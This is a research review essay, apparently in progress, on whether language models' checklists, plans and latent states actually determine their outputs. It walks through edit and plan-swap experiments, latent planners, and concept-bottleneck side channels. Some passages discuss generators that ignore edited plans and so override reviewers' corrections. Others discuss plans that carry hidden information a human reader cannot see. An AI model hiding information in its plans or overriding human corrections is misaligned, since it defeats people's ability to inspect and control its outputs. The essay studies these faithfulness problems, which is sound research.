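In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open language models that fill in a structure, such as a checklist, before they make a decision. This design is appealing because a teacher, for example, can correct one item on a grading checklist and expect the grade to change. The same model writes the structure and the decision, instead of a separate planner and generator, but the researchers replaced the structure and kept the input, as in the f01 run, where the generator gets the old question with a different plan.

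They chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns the structure into the decision, so each edit has exactly one correct result.

| Benchmark | Input | Structure | Edit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | A student's chemistry answer | 6–8 grading items, each True or False | Flip items | Grade |
| AVeriTeC | A claim and evidence | 1–7 yes-or-no questions | Flip answers | Supported or refuted |
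| TabFact | A statement and a table | A query over the table | Change columns or operators | True or false |
| CRUXEval | A short Python function and its argument | A line-by-line trace of the variables | Change one value | The function's output |

On RiceChem, the grade is the number of checklist items marked True. In one example, Qwen-3 8B marked seven of eight items True and gave a grade of 7. The researchers then changed one True to False and presented the edited checklist as the start of the model's own reply, without the earlier grade, so the model only had to add a grade. It gave a 6, as the rule requires. If it had given a 7 again, it would have either based the grade on the student's answer or miscounted.

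### Consistency before and after the edit

The consistency score before editing is the share of examples in which the model's decision is the one its own structure implies:

F_ID = (1/N) Σ 1[C(m) = y]

Here m is the model's structure, y is its decision, C is the fixed rule, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A high score doesn't prove that the model used the structure, because a model that graded the student directly and filled in the checklist without using it would still be consistent whenever it did both correctly.

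The strict score also requires the new decision y* to match the edited structure m*:

F_Strong = (1/N) Σ 1[C(m) = y and C(m*) = y*]

These are the averages over all 12 models:

| Benchmark | Consistent before | Consistent after | Both (strict score) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| TabFact | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
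| CRUXEval | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The gap is the consistency score before editing minus the strict score. Somov and colleagues report a gap of about 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four benchmarks, which matches the averages when the largest model is excluded. They conclude that the structures influence the decisions but don't reliably determine them.

The gap by itself is weak evidence of a bypass, because any mistake after the edit widens it. Suppose a model couldn't see the student's answer and counted the True items correctly 80% of the time, independently on each attempt. It would score 0.80 before editing and 0.64 on the strict score. This gap of 0.16 would be close to the RiceChem average, even though no bypass was possible. Comparing consistency before and after the edit is more informative, since counting mistakes should be about equally common in both.

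The strict score can also penalize a model that follows an edit. In another RiceChem example, Qwen-3 8B marked four items True but gave a grade of 6. When the researchers supplied the correct checklist, which had two True items, the model gave a grade of 2. It followed the new checklist, but the example still fails the strict score because the first grade didn't match the first checklist.

### Grading chemistry and running code

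Qwen-3 32B followed an edited RiceChem checklist about as often as its own, with a consistency of 0.85 before the edit and 0.86 after it. On CRUXEval, its consistency fell from 0.66 to 0.27 after the edit, and its strict score was 0.24. Counting errors can't explain a drop that large unless edited traces are much harder to follow than ordinary ones.

The likely reason is that the model can run simple code itself. In one CRUXEval example, a function adds 1 to its argument and doubles the result. With an argument of 3, the trace contains the intermediate value 4 and the output is 8. If someone changes the 4 to a 7, a model that follows the trace should return 14, while one that runs the function will still return 8. The trace doesn't include the doubling step, so even a model that follows it has to use the code, and may then detect that 3 + 1 isn't 7.

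Chemistry grades are harder to work out from the input. Without a checklist, the models gave the correct grade only 27% of the time on average, so they had no reliable alternative to using one.

Larger Qwen models were more consistent with their own traces but no better at following edited ones. From the 1.7B model to the 235B model, consistency before the edit rose from 0.26 to 0.74, while consistency after it fell from 0.26 to 0.17. Size doesn't always have this effect, since Llama-3.1 70B scored 0.60 before the edit and 0.47 after. The scores don't distinguish models that ran the code from models that made mistakes. Counting how many answers after the edit matched the function's true output would.

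### Why corrupting edits work better than correcting ones

The researchers corrupted a model's own structure if it was right and replaced it with the correct one if it was wrong. Most models followed the corrupting edits more often than the correcting ones, especially on RiceChem and TabFact. The two rates were closest on AVeriTeC.

The models may have resisted corrections because they received them only on examples they had already got wrong. A model that misreads a student's answer once may misread it again, even when given the correct structure. Otherwise, a bypass might be expected to make models follow corrections more often than corruptions. A correct structure agrees with the input, so both routes should lead to the right decision, whereas a corrupted structure contradicts the input.

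The comparison therefore mixes the direction of the edit with the difficulty of the example. A fairer test would take the examples the model got wrong and insert both the correct structure and a different incorrect one. If the model followed both equally often, the asymmetry would come from the examples, not the direction of the edit.

### Stronger instructions and preference training

The standard prompt doesn't mention that anyone may have edited the structure, so a model could reasonably treat a conflict with the input as an error. Somov and colleagues tried a prompt that mentioned possible edits and gave the structure priority. They then tried a stronger one that told the model to treat the structure as the ultimate truth.

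They also fine-tuned two models with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. In each pair, the better reply followed the edited structure and the worse one kept the original decision. The table gives strict scores.

| | Qwen-3 8B, standard | Qwen-3 8B, strongest prompt | Qwen-3 8B, trained | Llama-3.1 8B, standard | Llama-3.1 8B, strongest prompt | Llama-3.1 8B, trained |
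|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| TabFact | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| CRUXEval | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

The researchers describe the effect of prompting as limited and inconsistent, which fits these two models. Some larger models responded much more. With the strongest prompt, the AVeriTeC score rose from 0.50 to 0.76 for Qwen-3 32B and from 0.59 to 0.75 for Llama-3.1 70B, but fell from 0.10 to 0.01 for the 235B Qwen model.

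Preference training gave larger gains on RiceChem for Qwen and on CRUXEval for Llama, but the Llama result varied widely across three training runs (standard deviation 0.14). The AVeriTeC result for Qwen shows that testing only unedited runs can mislead. Training raised Qwen's accuracy from 0.63 to 0.92 and its consistency before editing from 0.72 to 0.93, so it appeared to follow its checklists far better. But its strict score barely moved, and the gap widened from 0.41 to 0.64.

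### Handing the decision to a tool

In another experiment, the model passed its structure to a program that applied the rule and returned the decision. Across eight models, the gap fell below 0.03 in most cases. The main exceptions were two small models on RiceChem, Gemma-2 2B (0.26) and Falcon-3 3B (0.18), which may have had trouble writing a valid tool call. The size of the improvement on AVeriTeC is uncertain because Qwen-3 8B's starting gap is 0.63 in the tool comparison but 0.41 in the main results.

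Somov and colleagues infer that much of the original gap came from the difficulty of applying the rule, but that on CRUXEval the models were bypassing the trace. The tool can't separate these explanations because it addresses both. It does the calculation, so the model only has to copy, and it prevents the bypass at the last step because the program receives only the structure.

Following the structure exactly didn't make the decisions more accurate. With the tool, average accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.28 on TabFact, from 0.59 to 0.50 on AVeriTeC and from 0.40 to 0.30 on CRUXEval, and it was nearly unchanged on RiceChem. Some of the drop may be due to invalid tool calls, but a model that can see the input can also sometimes reach the right decision despite a faulty structure, which the program can't do.

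### Accuracy gains and causal effects

An accuracy gain is the accuracy with a plan minus the accuracy without one, so answers the plan corrected and answers it made wrong cancel out, as they did for generator A. A causal effect on the output counts both kinds of change.

A plan can therefore have a large effect and still lower accuracy. On AVeriTeC, 11 of the models averaged 82% accuracy when they judged the claims directly and 61% when they filled in the checklist first.

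Another example is the drop from 36.5% to 27.0% that Berrayana and colleagues found with written plans. The diffusion model LLaDA-8B was planning for Llama-3.2-3B on DART-5, the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems. The scores are consistent with 73 and 54 correct answers out of 200 questions. If so, at least 19 answers changed from right to wrong. Counting changes in both directions, the total could be as high as 127, if the generator never solved the same question both with and without the plan.

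With 200 questions, the 9.5-point drop is only about twice its standard error. The score without a plan may also be unusually high, because the same model scored 28.0% on the easier DART-3 and the larger Llama-3.1-8B scored 20.5% on DART-5. LLaDA's written plans did help on the three easier levels, raising accuracy on DART-1 from 44.5% to 53.5%.

Llama also did worse on DART-5 with a written plan of its own (30.0%), so LLaDA's clumsy text may not fully explain the drop. A plan could lower accuracy whatever its content. Llama's answers on DART-5 averaged 41 tokens without a plan and 20 with LLaDA's plan, so it may have done less of its own working. The prompt with the plan also included instructions to ignore any explicit answer in the plan and to solve the problem from the hints and the question. Testing a blank plan in the same prompt would show how much of the drop came from these instructions.

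### What the latent channel's gain could mean

When LLaDA sent its plan as vectors through the trained projector, Llama's DART-5 score rose to 54.0%. The table gives percent accuracy on tests including AIME (a mathematics competition) and MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge).

| Plan given to Llama-3.2-3B | DART-1 | DART-3 | DART-5 | AIME | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 28.0 | 36.5 | 3.5 | 54.0 |
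| Written | 53.5 | 35.5 | 27.0 | 0.0 | 52.5 |
| 64 vectors | 78.5 | 57.0 | 54.0 | 12.5 | 52.0 |
| 128 vectors | 70.5 | 43.0 | 36.0 | 14.0 | 44.0 |
| 256 vectors | 70.0 | 50.0 | 52.5 | 14.0 | 15.5 |

Some tables in the 2025 paper call the generator "Llama-3.1-3B", but the description of the experiment and the matching scores identify it as Llama-3.2-3B. In the abstract of the follow-up, Latent-DARM, Berrayana and colleagues report an improvement on DART-5 from 27.0% to 36.0%. The 36.0% score is for 128 vectors and is no better than the generator's score without a plan.

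The clearest harmful effect came from the 256-vector plans, which cut the MMLU score from 54.0% to 15.5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The vectors changed what the generator wrote, perhaps by disrupting the format of its answers.

The gain on DART-5 is harder to interpret because the latent system had extra training. The researchers trained the projector on 35,000 questions, with 5,000 from each of the five DART levels and each of two science question sets. In each training step, they ran LLaDA and Llama on a question and adjusted the projector to make the correct answer more probable. The written-plan system was not trained this way. The 27-point difference between written and latent plans therefore reflects both the change of format and the training on similar questions.

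A trained projector could help even if its vectors contained no information about the particular question. They could act like a general instruction to answer mathematics problems briefly and in the expected format. Llama's answers on DART-5 averaged about 6 tokens with latent plans. The gain on AIME can't come from training on its questions, which weren't in the training data, but a general habit of answering this way could carry over from other mathematics problems.

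LLaDA alone scored 15.0% on DART-5. Even if it and Llama never solved the same question, together they would have solved only 51.5%, less than the latent system's 54.0%. The difference is within sampling error, but the two models almost certainly solved some of the same questions, which would put their combined total below 51.5%. The latent system therefore probably solved some questions that neither model solved alone, whether through cooperation or because of the training.

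The gain may also come from training Llama, the generator. In their description of Latent-DARM, Berrayana and colleagues state that they didn't fine-tune either model, but they also list LoRA adapters, small sets of trainable weights, on Llama's layers. If they trained those adapters, the generator learned from the 35,000 questions. The 2025 paper describes both models as frozen but reports the same accuracies, so it's unclear which description fits the results.

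A plan swap would show whether the content of the plans matters. Without retraining the system, the experimenter would give Llama each question with the vectors that LLaDA made for a different DART-5 question. If accuracy stayed near 54%, the gain would have little to do with question-specific content. If it fell sharply, Llama must be responding to that content, although misleading plans could cause some of the fall, apart from the loss of helpful ones. To separate these two effects, researchers could train a second system on mismatched plans from the start. Any improvement over 36.5% in that system would have to come from training. Neither paper reports these controls.

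### Blaming the planner or the generator

Berrayana and colleagues tried to find out which module caused the errors. They attributed a failure to the planner if replacing LLaDA with Llama as the planner fixed it, and to the generator if replacing Llama with LLaDA as the generator fixed it. They report that the planner caused most failures with written plans and the generator caused most failures with latent ones, and conclude that the latent channel communicates plans better.

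Their detailed figures only partly support this. With written plans, the generator accounted for a slightly larger share of failures than the planner on DART-1 to DART-4 (43.6% against 41.5% on DART-1, for example), but a smaller share on the other benchmarks. On DART-5, the planner's share rose from 10.1% with written plans to 21.2% with latent ones, and the generator's rose more, from 5.6% to 44.3%. Most DART-5 failures with written plans fit neither category.

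The generator's access to the question also undermines the method. LLaDA alone solved 80.0% of DART-1, compared with 44.5% for Llama. When LLaDA replaces Llama as the generator and succeeds, it may have solved the problem from the question without using the plan. Its success doesn't prove that the plan was good enough, so it doesn't prove that Llama was at fault.

### Has anyone made all four runs?

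No published test of a separate planner and language generator appears to include all four runs. An early study by Paul, West and colleagues (2024), *Making Reasoning Matter*, comes closest. They made three of the runs, leaving out the one that pairs the changed question with its own reasoning steps. From the drops in accuracy, they calculated a direct effect of the question and an indirect effect of the steps. Without the fourth run, they couldn't calculate the total effect or the interaction.

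On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ChatGPT had an indirect effect of 56.3 points and a direct effect of 1.0. GPT-4, which was more accurate, had an indirect effect of 21.0 and a direct effect of 30.0. Paul and colleagues found that GPT-4 often judged the swapped steps to be wrong and solved the original problem instead. The larger Qwen models seem to do something similar with edited code traces.

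They also built FRODO, in which one small model writes reasoning steps and another answers from the question and the steps. The second model's training data includes misleading steps paired with the wrong answers they imply, so the model can't fit the data from the question alone. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the indirect effect was 39.9 after this training and 32.2 after ordinary fine-tuning. FRODO's architecture suits a four-run test, but the researchers report only the indirect effect, which they measured with steps written by GPT-4.

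*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) reports that a general-purpose agent kept the structure of its declared plan in only a minority of runs, and in fewer still when the plans were long. This measures whether the actions resemble the plan, but the agent might have taken the same actions without it. *DCAS* (2026) describes tests of a coding model with no plan, its own plan, or a plan from a stronger model. All of these plans address the issue the coding model is trying to fix, so none of the tests is a plan swap.

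## What happens when the bypass is removed or weakened?

Experimenters can remove the bypass by withholding the raw input from a trained system's generator. This tests the original generator, but in a condition its training may not have covered. They can instead train a new system whose generator never receives the input. This avoids that problem, but the new generator may rely on the plan even if the original did not.

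### Withholding the input from a trained generator

In the example with 100 problems, the plans implied the right answer on 90 of them. Generator A followed its plans and generator B ignored them. If an experimenter deletes the questions and leaves the plans, A still gets 90 right and B gets almost none, so the test correctly shows which generator follows its plans.

A generator might solve the problem itself when it sees the question and read the plan only when the question is missing. With the question removed, it would also get 90 right, although it never reads a plan in ordinary use. A success therefore shows that a generator can work from the plan alone, but not that it normally does.

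A failure is also ambiguous. The plan may lack something the answer needs, such as the unit, or the generator may write nonsense because every prompt it was trained on contained a question. Substituting a question about a different train would keep the prompt in its usual form, but it would turn the test into a plan swap.

### Retraining without the input

If the experimenter retrains A and B on the plans alone, both could learn to get 90 right. The new B would depend entirely on its plans, so we can't tell from its score whether the old B used them.

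Retraining the generator can still provide evidence about the plans if the planner stays fixed. If a new generator that sees only the plans matches the original accuracy, the plans contain enough usable information for the task, and the original generator could have relied on them. If a well-trained new generator falls far short, the original must have used the question to get some of its answers right. Retraining the planner too changes the plans, so neither conclusion holds.

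### PLaT with and without the question

Wang and colleagues first described PLaT in January 2026. Its generator normally doesn't receive the question, but in their revised paper they also test one that does.

The planner is a language model that reads the question and converts its final internal state into a vector. It takes this vector as its next input, produces another, and so on. A separate generator, which Wang and colleagues call the decoder, writes up to eight tokens of text from each vector. The planner never receives this text. The system stops once the generator has written "The answer is:" and the full answer.

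One variant gives the generator all the vectors so far instead of only the current one. This doesn't open a bypass, because the earlier vectors are also part of the plan. A second variant does open one by adding the question to the generator's input.

Wang and colleagues trained each version on school mathematics problems, using a model with about a billion parameters, and sampled 128 answers to each test question. Pass@1 is the percentage of questions whose first answer was correct, and Pass@128 is the percentage with at least one correct answer among the 128. SVAMP and MultiArith are other sets of arithmetic word problems.

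| What the generator receives | GSM8K Pass@1 | GSM8K Pass@128 | SVAMP Pass@1 | MultiArith Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current vector | 36.20 | 80.59 | 43.00 | 84.63 |
| All vectors so far | 38.51 | 78.85 | 45.65 | 93.06 |
| Question and all vectors so far | 31.61 | 80.29 | 33.60 | 60.93 |

The last two rows give the cleaner comparison because they differ only in whether the question is included. Adding the question lowered Pass@1 on all three tests. It also lowered Pass@1 from 8.53 to 7.05 on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. But it raised Pass@128 on GSM8K by 1.4 points.

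### Why these scores don't reveal the route

The generator that sees the question may have used it and solved the problems less well than the planner would have. Or it may have ignored the question but been harder to train because of the longer input. The planner and generator train together, so the planner may also produce different vectors in each version, and this generator may have received a worse plan. The difference could also be due to chance, since the reported variation covers only new answers drawn from the same trained models, not retraining.

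Accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, but a plan swap on the third generator could help. Wang and colleagues don't report one, and they leave causal faithfulness to future work. They describe all the versions as decoupled because the text stays out of the planner's loop, so a decoupled system in their sense can still have a bypass.

The standard design guarantees that any information about the question in the answer came through the vectors. But the text that a person could inspect is not on that path. The generator writes each piece without access to the earlier ones, so editing an intermediate step would not change the later vectors or the text generated from them.

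One vector can also produce several texts. Wang and colleagues sampled ten texts at each position and got 4.6 different ones on average. In one case the most probable answer was −10, while a sample from the same vector gave the reference answer, 10. Someone who reads only one sample may therefore see a different step or answer than another sample would give.

### CVRR: removing the image before the answer

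In *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, Park, Jung and Kang (2026) first tested existing latent visual reasoners with the image still available. They replaced the latents with those from a blank image, those from an example with a different answer, or noise of the same size. Several models stayed close to their normal accuracy, and UniVLR's accuracy changed by at most 0.5 points. Jiang and colleagues had found larger drops for UniVLR, so the result for this model depends on the test.

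They then built Causal Visual Recurrent Reasoning (CVRR) from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model. It works as follows:

1. The image and question pass together through the first 21 layers. By then the states at the question's positions have absorbed much of the image.
2. Layer 21, now with a small set of trainable weights, updates the question states three more times. Each time it can read the image states, which stay fixed, and the new question state is the average of the old one and the layer's output.
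3. The system discards the image states and the cache, the stored results that later words would normally read. The upper layers write the answer from the final question states and a new cache made from the question text alone.

The final question states correspond to the plan and the upper layers to the generator. This closes the bypass for the image but not for the question text, so the model can still guess from the wording. The original model scored 35.6% on V* without any image information in its states.

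The choice of layer matters because the question states must already contain enough information from the image, while the image states must still have information to contribute. Park and colleagues swapped the image states between pairs of images that had the same question but different answers, at one layer after another. They placed the boundary just before the swap's effect on the answer began a sustained decline.

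### Accuracy without the bypass

CVRR reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all on most tests. The table gives percent accuracy and includes a control that Park and colleagues trained on the same data with the image still available. MMVP contains 150 pairs of similar images, and a pair counts as correct only if the model answers correctly for both images.

| Test | Original model | Control with bypass | CVRR | Best of six older methods, retrained without bypass |
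|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 79.6 | 80.6 | 81.2 | 39.8 |
| MMVP pairs | 47.3 | 52.0 | 52.7 | 2.7 |
| BLINK | 55.0 | 53.0 | 55.2 | 38.8 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 50.8 | 44.7 | 46.7 | 33.1 |

Each model was trained only once, and CVRR's lead over the control on V* is one question out of 191. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, CVRR scored 4.1 points below the original model, but the control scored 6.1 points below it, so the training data may have caused the drop.

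The older methods (LVR, Monet, SkiLa, Laser, UniVLR and HyLaR) scored between 75.9% and 82.7% on V* in their usual form. After retraining without the bypass, they scored between 35.6% and 39.8%, close to the text-only score, so their latents apparently carried almost no usable information about the image. This result doesn't show that the original models ignored their latents, because the models were retrained. The replacement tests provide better evidence about that.

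CVRR's question states also supported 75.4% accuracy on V* before any training, compared with 75.9% when the upper layers of the original model could read the image states too. Withholding the input from a trained generator made almost no difference here because image information had already reached the question states. When Park and colleagues retrained the system with updates that started from text-only states, it scored 37.2%, no better than most of the older methods.

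### What the updates contribute

Park and colleagues removed other parts of CVRR in turn, retraining wherever trainable weights remained.

| Version | V* (%) | MMVP pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full CVRR, three updates | 81.2 | 52.7 |
| One update | 78.5 | 50.7 |
| No updates | 75.4 | 22.7 |
| Three updates, without the learned change to the layer | 76.4 | 32.7 |
| Three updates that can't read the image states | 69.1 | 18.0 |
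| Text-only starting states | 37.2 | 2.0 |

The paper emphasizes the 12-point drop on V* when the updates can't read the image. That version did worse than the one with no updates, so some of the drop must come from those updates hurting performance. Comparing the full system to the version without updates gives a better estimate of their benefit, which is 5.8 points on V* and 30 on MMVP pairs.

More updates didn't steadily improve V* accuracy. Systems with two, three, five and seven updates scored 79.6%, 81.2%, 78.5% and 80.1%. Each system was trained only once, so these differences are too small to show which number of updates is best.

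To test whether the updates used the image states, Park and colleagues combined question states from one image with image states from its partner. Correct image states moved wrong question states towards the right answer, and wrong image states moved correct question states away from it. Each effect was 14.8 points larger than when they blocked the connection between the image and question states.

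### Replacing the required state

When Park and colleagues replaced CVRR's final question states with those from an example with a different answer, V* accuracy fell from 81.2% to 14.0%. When they used noise instead, it fell to 35.6%. The larger drop from the swap suggests that the generator followed the misleading content and was not merely disrupted by an unusual input.

They also gave the generator back the original image context. This raised accuracy only from 14.0% to 17.4% after the swap, and from 35.6% to 44.5% with noise. They present this as evidence that an alternative route can compensate for a damaged state. The compensation is weak, perhaps because CVRR's training never included that route. Reopening or closing a bypass after training can put a system in a condition it wasn't trained for.

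In another test, Park and colleagues kept the question fixed but swapped the states between the two images of each MMVP pair. The generator therefore received exactly what it had previously received for the other image and had to give the same answer. Accuracy fell from 73.3% to 26.7%. If each pair has two options and opposite correct answers, the swap reverses whether each answer is correct, so accuracy must be 100 − 73.3 = 26.7%. The result confirms that image information reached the generator only through the states, but it provides no further evidence about how the model uses them.

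Park and colleagues acknowledge that they impose the dependence by design rather than discovering it in a trained model. They also don't argue that every useful latent reasoner must lose its other visual routes. Their main finding is that a model can keep its accuracy under this restriction. They got similar results with InternVL3-9B, another vision-language model, which scored 75.9% without the bypass and 75.4% with it. Gemma-3-4B gets so little from the image that it had little accuracy to lose. It scored 40.3%, and a swap lowered that by only 7.3 points.

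### Concept bottlenecks with a side channel

Image classifiers called concept bottleneck models have a similar structure. One module predicts concepts that people can understand, such as "whiskers" and "tail", and a second module uses them to predict the label, such as "cat". A person can inspect and correct the concepts. But the label can't reflect anything the concepts leave out, so some designers add a side channel that carries more information from the image to the second module. The concepts correspond to the plan, the second module to the generator, and the side channel to the bypass.

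In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) measure how often the side channel changes the prediction. They define two ways to run the same model, with x for the image, c for the concepts, z for the side channel's value and y for the label:

default mode: p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) p(z|x) p(y|c, z)

bottleneck mode: p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) p(z) p(y|c, z)

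The sums run over all values of c and z. In bottleneck mode, z no longer depends on the image, so the image can affect the label only through the concepts. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images for which both modes predict the same label. A score of 1 means switching off the side channel never changed a prediction.

Debot and Marra say that a measured score of 60% on 1,000 images has a 95% interval of 58% to 62%. The inequality they cite gives a wider one, from about 56% to 64%.

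Redundancy can also make this score misleading, because the score measures the effect of removing the bypass. Under the first allergy rule, the generator warns if either the recipe or the plan mentions nuts. Replacing every recipe with plain rice would change none of the ordinary outputs, because the plan for the cashew dish still mentions nuts, so the score would be 1. But if a reviewer deleted the nuts from that plan, the generator would still print the warning because the recipe mentions them. A perfect score therefore doesn't guarantee that editing the plan will change the output.

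The value that replaces z can also affect the score. For models trained without a penalty on side-channel use, Debot and Marra typically replaced z with the side channel's average vector over the training images. This average may differ from the inputs the second module was trained on.

### Penalizing the side channel

Debot and Marra also turned the score into a training penalty for differences between the two modes' predictions. The penalty's weight sets how strongly training discourages reliance on the side channel. They tested the method on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and on pairs of handwritten digits that the model had to add.

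Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, even when the concepts contained everything the task required. The penalty reduced this reliance and made the models respond more to corrected concepts. The allergy example therefore shows how the score could fail, but the experiments generally did not show that failure. In one comparison on CelebA, accuracy was 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. The second module in that comparison was a single linear layer, and the penalty shifted its largest weights from unnamed side-channel values to concepts such as "gray hair".

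Reducing dependence on the side channel lowered accuracy much more when the second module was too simple for the task. In digit addition, the concepts identify both digits and therefore determine the sum. Yet models with a linear or similarly limited second module were very inaccurate unless they depended on the side channel, which was supplying a calculation rather than missing facts. Similarly, a generator that can't multiply would need help carrying out the plan "Multiply 60 by 3", even though the plan is complete.

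### Dropping the whole side channel during training

CREAM, the system introduced in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), weakens the bypass by switching off the whole side channel at random during training, so the model must sometimes predict labels from the concepts alone. After training, the side channel is normally left on, but an operator can switch it off.

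The table gives the percent accuracy of CREAM and of a version without the side channel. The column for true concepts gives the accuracy of a linear classifier that receives the correct concepts instead of predicted ones.

| Task | True concepts | CREAM without side channel | CREAM with side channel | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 8 concepts | 60.00 | 57.10 | 92.43 | 92.68 |
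| Clothing, 11 concepts | 100.00 | 92.31 | 92.38 | 92.68 |
| Bird species, 112 concepts | 100.00 | 71.13 | 72.90 | 74.91 |
| Smiling faces, 7 concepts | 84.51 | 80.69 | 80.92 | 78.47 |

The eight clothing concepts can't distinguish a T-shirt from a pullover or a shirt, because all three are "clothes" and "tops". Without a side channel, CREAM lost 35 points. Adding three concepts for the season made the set complete, and the loss almost disappeared. The loss from removing the bypass therefore depended mainly on what the concepts left out.

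Dropout had little effect on accuracy. When the concepts were complete, higher dropout rates reduced it slightly. When they were incomplete, CREAM's accuracy stayed close to the ordinary classifier's even at dropout rates near 100%. The side channel was available again at test time, and it had apparently learned enough from the few times it was active during training.

Kalampalikis and colleagues measure the concepts' importance with a method based on Shapley values, which divide a joint result among its contributors. If v is the reduction in prediction loss when the second module has the listed channels, the value of the concepts C alongside the side channel Z is:

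φ(C) = ½[v(C) − v(none)] + ½[v(C, Z) − v(Z)]

The first bracket is the gain from adding the concepts when the side channel is absent, and the second is the loss from removing them when it is present. Averaging the two gives a redundant source credit that a removal test would miss. The importance score is φ(C) divided by the sum of both channels' values. The researchers recommend keeping this score above 0.5 and found that a dropout rate of about 80% generally worked well.

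Some predictions can depend on the side channel even when the score is high. With eight clothing concepts, CREAM's score was 0.80, but its accuracy was 32 points higher than the true concepts alone allow, so about a third of its predictions must have depended on the side channel. Shuffling that channel between images lowered accuracy by 35 points, which confirmed this.

Debot and Marra compared their penalty with a version of this dropout on the face images. Dropout reduced reliance on the side channel only as long as accuracy didn't suffer, whereas the penalty could reduce it further. This is expected, because dropout trains the model to manage without the side channel but doesn't discourage using it when it is available.

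### Information can move into the plan

Even with the bypass closed, a plan can carry information that a person reading it wouldn't see. A concept bottleneck model with no side channel scored 91.19% on the clothing task with eight concepts, although the true concepts are only enough for 60%. The exact values of the model's concepts carried extra information, which researchers call concept leakage. For example, a value of 0.93 for "tops" might mean a shirt and 0.81 a pullover, while a person would read both as "tops".

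When Kalampalikis and colleagues replaced this model's concept values with correct ones, its accuracy fell towards 60%, because the corrections erased the hidden information. CREAM prevented this leakage by letting each label depend only on a few chosen concepts. Without those limits, the version of CREAM with no side channel scored 90.28% instead of about 57%.

A planner and generator that train together without a bypass could develop a similar code, since details of the input can reach the output only through the plan. In a written plan, the choice between two phrases that look equivalent to a reader might carry those details. None of these studies tested written plans for such a code. Training the planner separately would remove much of the training pressure to develop one. Paraphrasing the plans before the generator reads them could show whether the exact wording matters.

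### Should a designer keep the bypass?

The best reason to keep a bypass is that readable plans are incomplete. The clothing results show how much this can hurt performance, and most written plans leave out far more than those eight concepts. A bypass can also correct errors, which may be partly why accuracy fell on most benchmarks when Somov and colleagues handed the decision to a tool.

But a generator that can override the planner's mistakes can also override a reviewer's corrections. In both cases the plan conflicts with the input, and nothing in the plan indicates which one the generator should follow. This is a serious disadvantage if the plan is meant to let people control the output.

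A bypass also makes a deteriorating plan harder to notice. When Kalampalikis and colleagues removed up to 55% of the concepts from the bird task, accuracy barely changed because the side channel compensated. The concepts became less important, but an operator who monitored only accuracy would have missed this.

CVRR shows that closing the bypass needn't reduce accuracy if the plan can carry enough information. But people can't read CVRR's plan, so the system is no easier to inspect even though its output depends more on the plan. A readable plan can also avoid the loss of accuracy, as the 11 clothing concepts did, but someone has to know in advance what the task requires, which is much harder for open-ended questions than for sorting clothing into ten types.

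A designer could weaken the bypass rather than remove it. In the train example, the generator could receive the question with its numbers hidden. It would still have the unit and the passenger's name, but it would have to take the calculation from the plan. This resembles the masked-region training by Viveiros and colleagues, but the masking would continue in ordinary use. A reviewer who changed 180 to 240 would then control the number, but the generator could no longer check the speed.

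Another option is to run the system with and without the bypass and have a person check the cases where the answers differ. Debot and Marra's two modes make this possible for concept models, although this check would miss cases where both routes give the same wrong answer. The workload would depend on how complete the plans are. With eight clothing concepts, the two modes would give different answers on at least 32% of the images, which is too many for most reviewers to check.

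## Which tests tell a module that reasons from one that reads out the plan?

A plan swap can show that the generator uses its plan, but not how. A generator that answers 240 after receiving "80 × 3 = 240" may have copied the result or redone the multiplication. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs to try several kinds of replacement plan and score the part of the output that the plan should determine.

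### Choosing the output and the questions

Suppose the question is "Maria's train travels at 60 km/h for 3 hours; how far does she go?", the plan is "60 × 3 = 180", and the generator writes "Maria travels 180 km." The number should come from the plan, and the name has to come from the question. The experimenter should score the number and the name separately, because a score for the whole sentence would also count harmless rewordings, such as "Maria covers 180 km."

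The name is also a check on the experiment. If a replacement plan changes the number but leaves "Maria" in place, the generator is probably still working normally. If the name disappears too, the replacement may have disrupted the generator, so the new number is weak evidence about the plan's content.

The experimenter should include questions that the generator can solve alone and questions that it can't, and report them separately. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested how much difficulty matters when a single model writes its own reasoning. They took problems that Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, had solved in several written steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue with the question still in view. The continuations ended in a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K, where the model normally solved 86.5% of problems, and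 40.9% of the time on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks where it normally solved 57.9%.

Jia and Mu had altered numbers on GSM8K and statements on BBH, so they also tried the reverse. Altered statements led to errors in only 6.5% of GSM8K cases, while altered numbers did so in 64.5% of BBH multistep arithmetic cases. They attribute 98.8% of the variation that their analysis explains to the task and 0.8% to the kind of edit. But on the same BBH arithmetic, altered statements led to errors in at most about 24% of cases, so the kind of edit mattered a lot there. Testing only easy problems, or only one kind of edit, could badly underestimate how much a generator uses its plans.

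### Replacement plans

Each replacement below keeps the 60 km/h question in place and gives the generator something other than its own plan.

| Replacement | Train example | What is unfamiliar | How it can mislead |
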